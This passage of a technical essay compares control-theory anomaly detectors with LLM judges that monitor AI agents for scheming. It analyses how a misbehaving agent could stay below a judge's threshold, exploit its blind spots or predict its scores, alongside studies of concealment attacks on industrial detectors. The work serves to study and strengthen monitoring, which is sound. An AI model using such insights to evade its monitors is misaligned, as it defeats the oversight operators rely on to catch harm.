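The judge scores both kinds of upload the same way, perhaps because nobody gave it a list of the company's addresses. The honest agent and the misbehaving agent then both get a 1 on 60% of steps, a 2 on 30% and a 4 on 10%. The divergence between the two score distributions is zero, so no threshold or running sum can tell the agents apart, however many steps are observed.

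The trajectories themselves are easy to tell apart. Their divergence per step is

0.099 log(0.099/0.001) + 0.001 log(0.001/0.099) = 0.098 × log 99 ≈ 0.45

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the false-alarm probability of an ideal test falls like e^(−0.45k), it reaches 1 in 1,000 after about 15 steps.

That figure comes from a long-run rate, and the actual wait is somewhat longer because the evidence arrives in fixed amounts. Each outside upload adds log 99, or about 4.6, to the log-likelihood ratio. Each company upload subtracts 4.6, and reading or editing a file adds nothing. A guarantee of 1 in 1,000 requires a total of log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the test raises an alarm once outside uploads outnumber company uploads by two. The misbehaving agent triggers the alarm after 2/0.098, or about 20 steps on average. An honest agent has a 1 in 9,801 chance of ever triggering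 it.

The ideal test needs about 20 steps to detect the misbehaving agent in this example, but the judge would never detect it. The agent isn't trying to hide and may not know that there is a judge. It is stealthy only because the judge happens to confuse certain actions.

### Security with no attack distribution

Against a judge with threshold τ, stealth just means that s(X) stays below τ. To say what it would take to be safe from this, let h(x) be the harm that trajectory x does, and let c be the most harm the operator is willing to tolerate. The monitor is secure if

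s(x) ≥ τ for every trajectory x that the agent could produce with h(x) > c

This condition requires the judge to be adversarially robust, meaning that it classifies every input an adversary is allowed to choose correctly. An altered image usually has to stay close to an original, but an agent's trajectory does not, so the allowed inputs are all the harmful trajectories the agent can produce, which is a far larger set. If the judge is random, the condition has to hold with high probability for each trajectory separately.

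Neither P nor Q appears in the condition. Missed attacks are a worst-case problem for the operator, so an attack distribution would not help. The attacker needs only one harmful trajectory that scores below τ and can then use it every time. False alarms are still a statistical problem, because they depend on the distribution of honest behaviour. The operator has to limit them too, since a judge that flags everything satisfies the condition but is useless.

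Benchmarks measure average performance. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* tested its monitors on 7,500 trajectories in which agents ran real code in sandboxes. In half of them, the agent had secretly received a harmful side task and completed it. The score was the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%. Random guessing would score 0.1, and the monitors chosen on the two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866.

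This is a decent result for a monitor that had seen no examples from the test environments. Still, averaged over those thresholds, it missed about 500 to 550 of the 3,750 harmful trajectories. In a worst-case analysis, one miss is enough to show that harm can go undetected. These misses occurred even though no agent in the main experiments knew how the monitor worked.

Suppose a better judge caught all 3,750. Its miss rate would then be below about 0.08%, with 95% confidence, for trajectories produced in the same way. A larger test would lower that bound. But an adversary doesn't draw trajectories from the test set, and a test of any size can't show that no misses exist.

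### What closeness is worth in harm

The control literature uses a system's dynamics to relate stealth to harm, as in the bound on the damage an ε-stealthy attacker can do. For agents, we can derive a cruder bound without using dynamics. The comparison below is our own derivation from standard definitions, not a published result about agent monitoring.

Suppose harm lies between 0 and some maximum H, and that the trajectory determines it. For any level t, "the harm exceeds t" is an event, and its probabilities under Q and P can differ by at most the total variation distance, TV(Q, P). Expected harm is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all levels from 0 to H. Therefore

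E_Q[h] − E_P[h] = ∫₀ᴴ (Q(h > t) − P(h > t)) dt ≤ H × TV(Q, P)

An attacker whose trajectories are nearly indistinguishable from honest ones can add very little expected harm. This holds even if the system is nonlinear and the noise is not Gaussian.

In the four-action example, suppose an outside upload costs $10,000 and the other actions cost nothing. Expected harm per step is $10 for the honest agent and $990 for the misbehaving one. The $980 increase exactly meets the bound, which is $10,000 times 0.098, the distance between the two agents' single-step distributions. Over 20 steps the distance grows to about 0.87, so the bound is not much tighter than the maximum possible harm. This matters little, because an ideal test would probably have caught the agent by then.

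Now put the laws of the score in place of the laws of the trajectory. The distance between them is zero, while the extra harm is still $980 a step. In fact the attacker could do slightly better. For each score σ, let w(σ) be the worst harm among all trajectories with that score. An attacker who reproduces the honest distribution of scores exactly, but always picks the worst trajectory available at each score, causes an expected harm of

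E_P[w(s(X))]

In the example this is $1,000 a step, because every step that scores 4 becomes an outside upload. The distribution of scores doesn't limit w. If there is a disastrous trajectory at every score, the attacker can cause the maximum harm every time while the scores keep their normal distribution.

The robustness condition would restore a fairly strong bound on undetected harm, because it requires w(σ) to be at most c for every score σ below τ. But establishing that the condition holds for a neural network is a hard problem in itself.

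### Where the trajectory bound is empty

Even the bound on trajectories can be worthless. Suppose an attacker behaves honestly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and causes a catastrophe in the other. The total variation distance is at most 0.001, but if the catastrophe costs $10 billion, the bound still allows $10 million of expected harm per run. The distance is small only because 999 of the runs contain nothing to detect, and an ideal test might well recognise the bad run at once.

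KL divergence handles rare events better. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as h/H,

kl(E_Q[h/H], E_P[h/H]) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)

where kl(q, p) is the divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities q and p of heads. Say that honest agents cause a catastrophe in one run in a million, and that the attacker's total divergence is 0.02. Pinsker's inequality turns this divergence into a total variation distance of at most 0.1, so the simpler bound lets the attacker cause a catastrophe in about 10% of runs. The sharper inequality allows only about 0.29%. That is a big improvement, but it is still some 2,900 times the honest rate, and with a large enough H it remains intolerable. It also presupposes that somebody knows the honest rate of a one-in-a-million event.

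The bound fails in a different way if the harm lies outside the recorded trajectory. In the case of the unstable plant, the record contained only readings from a sensor that an attacker had falsified, so it didn't show the harm. An agent could cause the same problem by acting through a tool that keeps no logs or by spreading its work over several accounts.

The bound can hold even when the harm comes after the run. For example, a bad edit may do its damage a year later. The bound does require that a given record have the same expected consequences whether an honest or a dishonest agent produced it.

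Another, more practical weakness is that nobody can calculate TV(Q, P) for a language-model agent. The bound shows what an operator could conclude if the trajectory laws were close, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether they are.

### The chi-squared test is a classifier too

One might object that none of this is unique to judges. The chi-squared test also reduces rich data to one number, and it missed the attacker who correlated the tank's neighbouring residuals.

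This is all true, and the parallel goes further than the objection requires. Control engineers compute a reachable set by solving a worst-case problem over inputs, without assuming a distribution of attacks, so they have a robustness problem too.

Before switching the machine on, an engineer using model-based residuals can calculate how much error the chi-squared test could miss. The residuals that pass the test fill an ellipsoid, and the engineer can use the dynamics model to work out how each one affects the estimate. On the leaky tank, for example, the residuals that pass can together produce an error of at most 21 cm.

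Sometimes the possible harm is infinite, as it is for the tank without a leak, but the engineer finds this out in advance and can respond, for instance by installing another sensor. No such calculation exists for the trajectories that a judge scores below 4. The only general way to find out whether a trajectory scores below 4 is to run the judge on it, and the score doesn't measure how much harm the trajectory would do.

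### Can training recover the likelihood ratio?

A more serious objection is that a good judge need not lose anything that matters. The best test between two laws uses only the likelihood ratio, Q(x)/P(x), and a classifier trained on examples of both kinds learns to approximate a function of it. If half of the examples are misbehaviour, the ideal output is the probability

Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

and this is a sufficient statistic.

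Some operators ask for a suspicion score that can be read as a probability. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that review an agent's planned steps, includes a prompt for a score from 0 to 100, which the judge can think of as "the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical". A score of 50 means that the judge has no idea, and the prompt discourages round numbers. These instructions don't guarantee that a language model's score is a valid probability.

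But suppose the training works perfectly. In the four-action example, the ideal judge gives a score of 50 to reading or editing a file, 1 to a company upload and 99 to an outside upload. These three scores preserve all 0.45 nats per step, which removes the blind spot.

An agent with a different kind of misbehaviour leaves uploads alone but sabotages the code, so it edits files in 60% of steps and reads them in 30%. Its trajectories diverge from honest ones by 0.3 log 2, or about 0.21 nats per step. Going by the long-run rate, a test designed for this agent would need about 33 steps to bring false alarms down to 1 in 1,000. The ideal judge, however, scores both reading and editing at 50, so its scores have exactly the same distribution for this agent as for an honest one, and it cannot tell the two apart.

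So the likelihood ratio is sufficient for the one pair of laws that it compares, whereas a reversible statistic such as the residual is sufficient for every pair. An engineer who has the residuals can invent a new test next year for an attack that nobody has thought of yet. With only the scores of a judge trained on outside uploads, the evidence of sabotage is gone. (An operator who has kept the trajectories can go back and look again, which is a good reason to keep them.)

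Training the judge on many kinds of misbehaviour helps up to a point, because the judge learns the ratio for the average of those kinds, and an attacker can behave in ways that don't resemble that average.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* gives mixed evidence on how close real judges come. Two automated pipelines each generated 1,000 synthetic trajectories from a single written definition of scheming. Monitor prompts that did better on this data also tended to do better in the real sandboxes, which suggests that the monitors had learned something more general than the quirks of their training examples.

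Then progress stopped. Choosing the best of 15 prompts worked about as well as anything else the researchers tried, and heavier automated optimization mostly brought no gain or made results worse. With one exception, refining the best prompts by hand didn't help significantly either. Fixing one kind of error tended to create another. That leaves average performance about the same, but it is discouraging for a worst-case guarantee, because removing one blind spot tends to open a new one.

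Differences between synthetic and real misbehaviour probably don't explain this result. A monitor tuned on 1,000 separate trajectories from the test environments themselves scored 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 0.83, no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic data. Fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6, on all 2,000 synthetic examples also brought no significant improvement over picking a good prompt. Both experiments were small, and more thorough training might do better.

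It's unclear what causes the ceiling. The monitors may be missing evidence in the trajectories, or removing the agent's reasoning may also remove the evidence. With a dynamics model, one could calculate the divergence and find out. Without one, the best possible score is unknown, so nobody can say how far 0.866 falls below it.

### What the attacker is allowed to know

Control theorists assume that attackers know a great deal. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, the attacker knows the whole dynamics model and every command the controller issues. Murguia and Ruths also assume the attacker knows the CUSUM detector's running sum. The limits on harm already account for all this knowledge, so they don't change if the plant's design leaks.

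Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a practical reason for assuming a well-informed attacker. Modern installations collect a lot of data, and an attacker who obtains past records can build a statistical model of the system. This makes it hard to predict which attack will occur, so they study what any attack could achieve. Their analysis does not rely on hiding the detector from the attackers. In their model, each of several attackers controls one sensor and adds random noise to its readings, without communicating with the others. Together, the attackers try to make the readings as uninformative as possible about the true state, while keeping the KL divergence of the falsified readings from normal ones small.

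An attacker's chance of evading a learned score can depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the judge. An attacker who knows nothing about it and misbehaves in whatever way comes naturally will evade it at its average miss rate, around 14% for the monitors above. An attacker who knew which harmful trajectories the judge underrates would choose among those and could succeed nearly every time. Keeping that knowledge secret could therefore reduce the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to around 14%, but a benchmark with uninformed agents measures only the lower rate.

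Relying on a secret can be reasonable, as it is with random passwords, because their strength can be calculated and their owners can replace them quickly. Secrecy is less dependable for a judge because nobody can work out how many harmful trajectories it underrates, and rewriting its prompt may not fix most of those errors if they come from the underlying model.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* shares its synthetic scheming data only with selected safety researchers, partly because the data could help people study how to evade monitors. But it publishes several of its best monitor prompts and names the model they work well with, so that others have a baseline to build on. Both decisions are reasonable, but an operator who deploys one of those prompts unchanged should assume that the attacker has read it, and the 0.866 was not measured under that assumption.

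The agent may also have more information about the detector than an ordinary intruder would. If it runs on the same model as the judge, or on one trained on much the same text, it might predict fairly well which actions the judge will score as suspicious without seeing the judge's prompt.

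## What happened when industrial systems adopted learned detectors?

Researchers in industrial control have already tried something like the move from model-based residuals to learned judges. Writing a dynamics model for a whole water plant takes a lot of engineering work, so over the past decade they have built detectors that learn normal behaviour from recorded sensor data instead. The plants still obey the same physics, so the change is a partial natural experiment in removing the written model while keeping nearly everything else the same.

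### Reconstruction error as a score

A common design uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it only on readings from normal operation. The network picks up regularities in these readings, such as a pressure that rises whenever a certain pump runs. Afterwards it should reproduce normal readings accurately and abnormal ones badly. With n sensors, the score is the mean squared reconstruction error

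ε = (1/n) Σ (r(i) − v(i))²

where r(i) is the reading of sensor i and v(i) is the network's reproduction of it. No formula gives the distribution of ε in normal operation, so the threshold has to come from data. In the detector that Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, set out to evade, it was the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. The detector also averaged the error over several steps to avoid alarms from single odd readings.

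Reconstruction error and a Kalman filter's residual both measure the difference between a reading and its expected value, but the filter computes that value before the reading arrives, while the autoencoder computes it partly from the readings under test. Suppose two gauges on one tank always agree in normal operation, and the network has learned to output their average for both. The tank is overfilling, at 90 cm. If an attacker makes one gauge report 60, the network outputs 75 for both and the mean squared error is 225. If the attacker makes both report 60, the error is zero, because 60 is a normal level.

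### Concealment in two water systems

Erba and colleagues studied attackers who disturb a plant while falsifying the readings that the detector receives. The false readings go only to the supervisory computer where the detector runs, not to the local controllers that operate the pumps and valves.

One of the two datasets, BATADAL, comes from a simulated town water network and has 43 variables sampled every 15 minutes. The other, WADI, comes from a small working plant built for research in Singapore and has 82 variables sampled every second.

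The informed attacker knew everything about the detector, including its threshold, and could test false readings on the detector before sending them. The uninformed attacker knew only that the detector used some form of deep learning, so it recorded normal traffic, trained a separate autoencoder on it, and used that network to make abnormal readings look normal. For comparison, a replay attacker sent readings from an earlier day.

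The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of attacked time steps that it flagged.

| Attacker | BATADAL (simulated) | WADI (testbed) |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay, all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Informed, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Uninformed, all sensors | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay, one controller's sensors | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Informed, one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.12 |
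| Uninformed, one controller's sensors | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The success of full replay is weak evidence about learned detectors, because any method that uses only the replayed readings will struggle to detect it. Those readings come from a normal day and contain nothing abnormal, except perhaps when the replay starts or stops.

Replaying only some of the sensors is riskier for the attacker, because the replayed readings may not match those from the other sensors. On BATADAL, when the researchers picked sets of sensors that favoured the attacker, replay raised recall above 0.60 until it covered 40 of the 43 variables. They conclude that replay fails for anyone who controls less than 95% of the variables. That conclusion is too strong, since replaying the sensors of a single controller on the same network lowered recall to 0.36.

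The other two attackers avoided most of these contradictions. On WADI, the informed attacker cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82 sensors. Not knowing the detector only mildly handicapped the uninformed attacker. It did as well as the informed one on BATADAL, and with 16 hours of normal data it brought recall on WADI down to 0.24. The same false readings also lowered the recall of detectors built on two other kinds of neural network. The attacks probably work without knowledge of the detector because a plant's normal data determine what the detector accepts, and anyone who can record the plant's traffic can collect the same data.

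Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the testbed and simulated the falsified readings. It caught four of five physical manipulations when the readings were accurate, but none when either kind of attacker falsified the readings to hide them. In seven hours of normal operation it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each, which made up nearly 5% of the time.

Training on recorded data also gives attackers a new way to tamper with a detector. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, used backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker plants in a network and triggers with a chosen pattern. The pattern lowered the detector's recall by 0.477 for the anomalies it concealed.

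### What the failed detectors were checking

Some learned detectors that don't use neural networks also have this weakness. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four such detectors with deceptions that require no knowledge of the plant's physics or the alarm threshold. The crudest deception freezes every sensor at its average value.

| Detector | What it checks | Recall before | Frozen readings | Full replay |
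|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | The recent history of one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mined rules | Relations among all sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Autoregression with CUSUM | The next reading of one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine | Three sensors, now and 100 steps later | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The detectors ran on different datasets, so the "before" column doesn't rank them.

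PASAD measures how far a sensor's recent readings lie from the centre of the cluster that normal readings form. If a sensor is stuck at its average value, its readings lie close to the centre, so the detector treats them as normal, even though no working tank produces constant readings.

The second detector mines its data for rules that hold in normal operation, for example that a certain level rises after a certain pump starts. No pump starts in a frozen record, so there are hardly any applicable rules to violate. Reporting actuator states that never occur in practice had a similar effect because no rule covers them, and combining these states with random sensor readings reduced recall to 0.05. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild this detector from its published description and could not reproduce its original results on two other datasets, so these figures are less certain than the rest.

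The autoregressive detector's failure is the most instructive because this detector does use a residual. It predicts each reading from the previous 20 and feeds the prediction errors into a CUSUM. Constant readings are very easy to predict, so the errors shrink and the running sum stays at zero. Random readings with the sensor's full normal spread raised alarms, but when the attacker reduced the spread to 80% of normal, recall was only 0.05.

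A dynamics model alone would not have prevented this. If the sensor on the original tank freezes while the pump is idle, the Kalman filter's residual also shrinks to zero, and neither the chi-squared test nor the CUSUM reacts to residuals that are too small. However, the model gives normal residuals a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the chance that ten in a row fall within 0.1 cm of zero is about 1 in 10¹⁴. An engineer who thinks of this check can add it immediately. The same check would work on the autoregressive residuals, with their standard deviation estimated from data. Once the pump starts, the Kalman filter has a further advantage because its prediction changes while the frozen reading does not. A detector that uses only one sensor's past readings can't make that comparison.

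The support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary, withstood both frozen and random readings. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed the later readings from its input, freezing the sensors at their medians cut recall from 0.99 to zero. When they gave it only one sensor's readings, from both times, every deception worked. The classifier was robust because it checked relations between sensors and across time together. The attack examples in its training data were not the reason, since a version trained only on normal data was just as robust. Full replay still defeated the classifier, and the researchers did not try attacks designed specifically for it.

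In *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2022) extended the work to six detectors and found them generally susceptible. Against each one, at least one of the simple deceptions worked better than earlier attacks designed for neural networks. Their released code covers autoencoders and the first three detectors in the table, but apparently not the support vector machine, so the finding probably shouldn't count against that detector, the only one that had held up.

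Erba and Tippenhauer report in *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attacker with full knowledge can completely evade a wide range of detectors, including ones that don't use neural networks.

### Attackers that learn by trying

An attacker without this knowledge may be able to acquire it by experiment. *Query-Based Black-Box Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues) describes an attacker who sees only the sensor readings and whether an alarm has gone off. A restart or a recovery manoeuvre might reveal the alarm. The attacker falsifies one sensor's readings, trains a neural network to imitate the detector, and uses the imitation to choose the next attempt. After each alarm, the attacker waits for the system to settle, which keeps the alarms far apart.

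The researchers tested the method on numerical simulations of a vehicle platoon, a quadrotor, an electric motor and an aircraft's pitch control. The method needed 154 to 526 attempts to build an attack that stayed undetected for 150 steps, compared with 716 to 1,424 for a random search. While it was learning, the alarm rate was about 0.35%, below the 1% limit the researchers had set for false alarms in normal operation. In CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, false GPS readings steered a lane-keeping car off the road and into a fire truck without triggering an alarm.

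These experiments used chi-squared and CUSUM tests on residuals from a state estimator, so the result isn't evidence against learned detectors. An attacker can still find the threshold by trial and error when the detector uses a dynamics model, but any limit on harm derived from that model already accounts for an attacker who knows the threshold. A judge that blocks an action and lets the agent try again also reveals its verdict each time, much as the alarms do in these experiments.

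*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The attacker earned reward for both disrupting a plant and avoiding detection. Earlier attacks of this kind, mostly on power grids, ran only in simulators such as MATPOWER and Simulink. This attacker trained in a simulated copy of a liquid-mixing plant and then ran against a physical testbed with Siemens controllers. It delayed messages between the controller and the equipment without falsifying any readings. Such delays wear out the valves and spoil the mixture.

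Five neural-network detectors had a recall between 0.84 and 0.99 against random delays. Against the attacker's slow, cautious strategy, recall depended on what the attacker knew:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Partial | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Full | 0.001 or less |

The first row makes the detectors look better than they were, because only about 51% of their alarms were correct. If attacks made up half of the test data, the detectors must have flagged about 68% of normal periods and 70% of attacked ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The attack may not be the only cause. The evaluation also changed the plant's dynamics and noise to test whether the attack would transfer, and those changes could have made the detectors less accurate too.

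The damage was moderate. In validation runs, the researchers' chosen setting reduced throughput by 4.1% and increased actuator cycles by 7.9%. Giving disruption more weight in the reward raised the increase in cycles to 10.8%, while average recall rose only from 0.12 to 0.16. Like the ε-stealthy attacker, this attacker faced a trade-off between stealth and harm, but the researchers could find it only by experiment.

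### A guarantee without a known noise law

Some detectors keep a statistical guarantee with less prior knowledge than the chi-squared test requires. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) presents one for linear systems where the defender doesn't know the noise distribution or the attacker's strategy. The noise must be independent from step to step and sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution, or rarer. The defender also needs an upper limit on the size of the noise covariance.

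When a plant's whole state can be measured, the learned detector provably raises few false alarms as long as the attacker acts intermittently, and it rarely misses an attack that is strong enough. A formula gives the threshold. In experiments on systems with only partial measurements, the detector performed about as well as an optimal CUSUM designed for Gaussian noise and one particular attack.

This disproves the idea that a detector must have an exact null distribution to offer any guarantee. It is a weaker counterexample than the authors' term "data-driven" suggests, though, because the detector still contains a dynamics model. Let z(t) be the measured state, and let F be the matrix that takes the state from one step to the next while the controller is running. With its terms collected, the quantity that the detector checks is

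T(t) = ½ (F z(t−1) − z(t)) + ½ (I − F) z(t−2)

where I is the identity matrix. The first bracket is an ordinary residual with its sign reversed, and nobody can compute it without F.

It also seems possible to estimate F from normal records. In a linear system, an error in F causes a prediction error no larger than the error in F times the size of the state, so an engineer could raise the threshold to allow for it. An autoencoder has no comparable bound, because its accuracy on the training data doesn't limit its error on readings far from those data, and an attacker is free to search among such readings.

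### How far the comparison reaches

None of the concealment studies ran the same attacks against a model-based detector on the same plant, so they don't show how much detection ability was lost by giving up the dynamics model. Full replay could evade both kinds of detector. The missing limit on harm comes from which readings the attacker falsifies, not from the use of learning. In the analysis by Murguia and Ruths, the false readings also steer the controller, so limiting the residual limits the damage. The attackers studied by Erba and colleagues falsify only the detector's copy of the readings and do their damage elsewhere. If they control every sensor in that copy, no threshold on it can limit the damage, whether or not the detector is learned.

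The studies support the narrower conclusion that detectors with respectable scores on benchmark attacks accepted readings that any engineer would have rejected. Nobody knew which physical relations each detector had learned until somebody tested it, whereas in a dynamics model those relations are written out explicitly. The support vector machine learned enough of them to stop crude deceptions, but its designers would have had trouble proving in advance that it would.

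Agents are harder to monitor than industrial systems because they have no physics for a detector to learn. A water network goes through much the same cycle every day, so two weeks of records cover most of what it normally does. An agent gets a different request each time, and no conservation law connects one action to the next. Behaviour that is normal for one user may be alarming for another.

Agents' records are text instead of numbers, which makes monitoring easier in some ways and harder in others. An attacker on a plant can adjust a reading slightly and see whether the reconstruction error falls, whereas a command usually stops working if someone changes it at random. But there are far more possible commands than plausible tank levels, and many different commands do the same harm. The judge's main advantage is that text has meaning, so the judge can compare an action with what the user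 asked for, while an autoencoder has no information about what the plant's operator wanted.

The plant defenders' best protection was probably the sensors that attackers hadn't tampered with. An agent's record contains less data of this kind, because the agent chooses every action in it. Tool outputs are the closest equivalent, since they usually come from systems the agent doesn't control. Anthropic's judge isn't shown these outputs, so that instructions planted in them can't reach it. This is sensible, but it gives up a possible cross-check.

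However, if the operator records the agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach, the agent can't show a record of normal activity while doing something else, as the replay attacker did. Its harmful actions have to appear in the record, though it can disguise them. This makes monitoring easier than in the studies by Erba and colleagues. The delayed-message attack in Pasikhani and colleagues is a closer parallel, because that attacker also had to do its damage through real events that the detectors could observe. It still evaded detection almost completely when it had full knowledge of the detectors.

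Agent operators can also collect far more examples of misbehaviour than plant owners, who can't damage a plant thousands of times to get them. Erba and colleagues ruled out adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to a detector's training data, because their detectors learned only from normal operation and the defender had no attacks to train on. An agent's operator can run thousands of misbehaving agents in a sandbox and train the judge on the misbehaviour it misses.

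## Does the false-alarm guarantee survive?

The false-alarm guarantee mostly survives. An operator can collect a judge's scores for honest agents and set the threshold from those, even though they can't calculate the scores in advance. The resulting guarantee needs no dynamics model and assumes nothing about the attacker's behaviour. It does assume that honest trajectories will keep resembling the ones collected, and there is a fair amount of evidence about when that assumption fails.

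### Thresholds from a formula

For m sensors and a target false-alarm rate A, Murguia and Ruths set the chi-squared threshold at

α = 2 P⁻¹(m/2, 1 − A)

where P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized incomplete gamma function, a standard routine in statistical software. With two sensors the formula reduces to −2 log A, so a 5% rate gives a threshold of 5.99. The plant's matrices don't appear in it because the factor Σ⁻¹ in the statistic has already accounted for them. Normal residuals are independent, so the wait until the next false alarm averages 1/A steps, or 20 here.

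*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) does the same for a detector that sums the statistic over the last ℓ steps. The sum of independent chi-squared variables is also chi-squared, so only the degrees of freedom change, from m to mℓ. With two sensors and a window of ten steps, a 5% false-alarm rate gives a threshold of 31.4. But neighbouring windows share nine of their ten steps, so false alarms come in clusters. The 5% is still the share of steps with a false alarm, but it no longer gives the average wait for one.

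The CUSUM has no such formula, because its running sum depends on its own past. Murguia and Ruths approximate it with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. They divide the range from zero to the threshold τ into N bands. The chi-squared distribution gives the probability of moving from any band to any other in one step, and these probabilities fill a matrix R. The expected number of steps to a false alarm from each band is then

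μ = (I − R)⁻¹ 1

where 1 is a column of ones. The false-alarm rate is one divided by the first entry of μ, which is the wait for a sum that starts at zero. For the tank's CUSUM, with b = 1.5 and τ = 6, five bands give a wait of about 75 steps and a rate of about 1.3%. As the number of bands grows, the approximation converges to the exact rate. An engineer who wants a different rate adjusts τ and repeats the calculation.

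### Known dynamics, unknown noise

All of this requires Gaussian noise. *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations* (Li and Martínez, 2020) keeps the plant's matrices and the Kalman filter but allows any light-tailed noise distribution, which excludes only noise with frequent extreme values. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution.

Before deployment, the engineer records N residuals from normal operation. The detector then compares this sample with the last T residuals using the Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions were piles of sand, this distance would be the least average work needed to reshape one pile into the other. The detector can compute it at every step with a linear program.

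The threshold is the sum of two margins, one for the distance between the recorded sample and the true distribution and one for the distance between the recent window and the true distribution. Both margins come from a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sample is likely to stray from the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose the engineer wants a 5% false-alarm rate and lets the first distance exceed its margin with probability 1%. The second distance may then exceed its margin with probability 4.04%, because 0.99 × 0.9596 = 0.95. If neither distance exceeds its margin, the two samples can't be further apart than the threshold.

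The 5% is a ceiling, and the true rate may be far below it. The margins shrink slowly when there are many sensors. In one version of the bound, halving a margin with ten sensors takes about a thousand times as many residuals. The constants in that bound depend on the unknown noise distribution, so the engineer may have to estimate them from data. Li and Martínez also assume that the recorded residuals are independent, but this may not hold if the noise isn't Gaussian. Recording the residuals at well-spaced times would probably help.

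The dynamics model subtracts the effects of the pump commands and the water level, so residuals from March and June have the same distribution even if the operator runs the tank differently in those months. A suspicion score has no such correction for what the agent is doing.

### A threshold from a sample

With a judge, the operator can use ranks instead of a formula. The operator collects n trajectories from honest agents as a calibration set and records the highest suspicion score that each one reached at any step. An honest agent then produces one more trajectory. If the n + 1 trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution, the new one's highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding all the others.

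This argument doesn't depend on how the judge works or on the distribution of its scores. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply a general form of it called conformal risk control. Their rule picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) × R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where R̂ is the share of calibration trajectories that would trigger an alarm and ε is the target rate. Even when R̂ is zero, the left side is 1/(n + 1). A target of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 normal trajectories, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. With fewer, the only way to keep the guarantee is never to raise an alarm.

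The 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but the operator has only one. If the highest score in that set happens to be low, the same low threshold applies to every later trajectory. The probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds r is (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹, which is about 5% when r is 0.3%. So about one in twenty operators who follow this procedure will average 30 or more false alarms per 10,000 trajectories when they expect 10.

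An operator who finds this unacceptable can use a stronger guarantee, which keeps the false-alarm rate below the target for all but a small fraction of calibration sets. Holding the rate to 0.1% with 95% confidence requires 2,995 normal trajectories, again with the highest score as the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues test both guarantees and recommend the stronger one when a single violation would have serious consequences and there is enough data.

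A coarse score can also make the target false-alarm rate unattainable. If a judge gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, and 0.5% of normal trajectories reach a 10 at some step, no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The operator can either flag every trajectory that reaches a 10 and accept a rate of 0.5%, or flag nothing. A finer score, such as the probability of a "yes", would avoid this.

### Evidence that accumulates

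Using the highest score accounts for repeated checks, since it allows for an alarm at any step. But it ignores all the other scores, so an agent that scores 6 out of 10 at every step looks no worse than one that reaches 6 only once. *E-valuator*, by Sadhuka and colleagues, accumulates evidence across steps, much as the CUSUM does.

Their null hypothesis is that the agent's final answer will be correct, so a false alarm is an alarm on a successful run. For a suspicion monitor, the corresponding null hypothesis is that the agent is honest. Let p₁ be the law of the scores under the null hypothesis and p₀ their law under the alternative. After t steps, the statistic is

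M(t) = p₀(S(1), …, S(t)) / p₁(S(1), …, S(t))

with M(0) = 1. This is a density ratio, the same likelihood ratio that the ideal test in the four-action example used, but computed from scores instead of actions. Because it uses the joint law of the whole sequence, the scores may depend on one another in any way.

Suppose a judge marks each step high or low. Honest agents get a high on 10% of steps and misbehaving agents on 30%, independently at each step. Every high multiplies M by 3, and every low multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. For an honest agent the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so M doesn't tend to grow. M is then a test martingale, a process that starts at 1, never goes negative and stays level on average. A test martingale is the simplest kind of e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average under the null hypothesis never exceeds 1, no matter when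 one stops.

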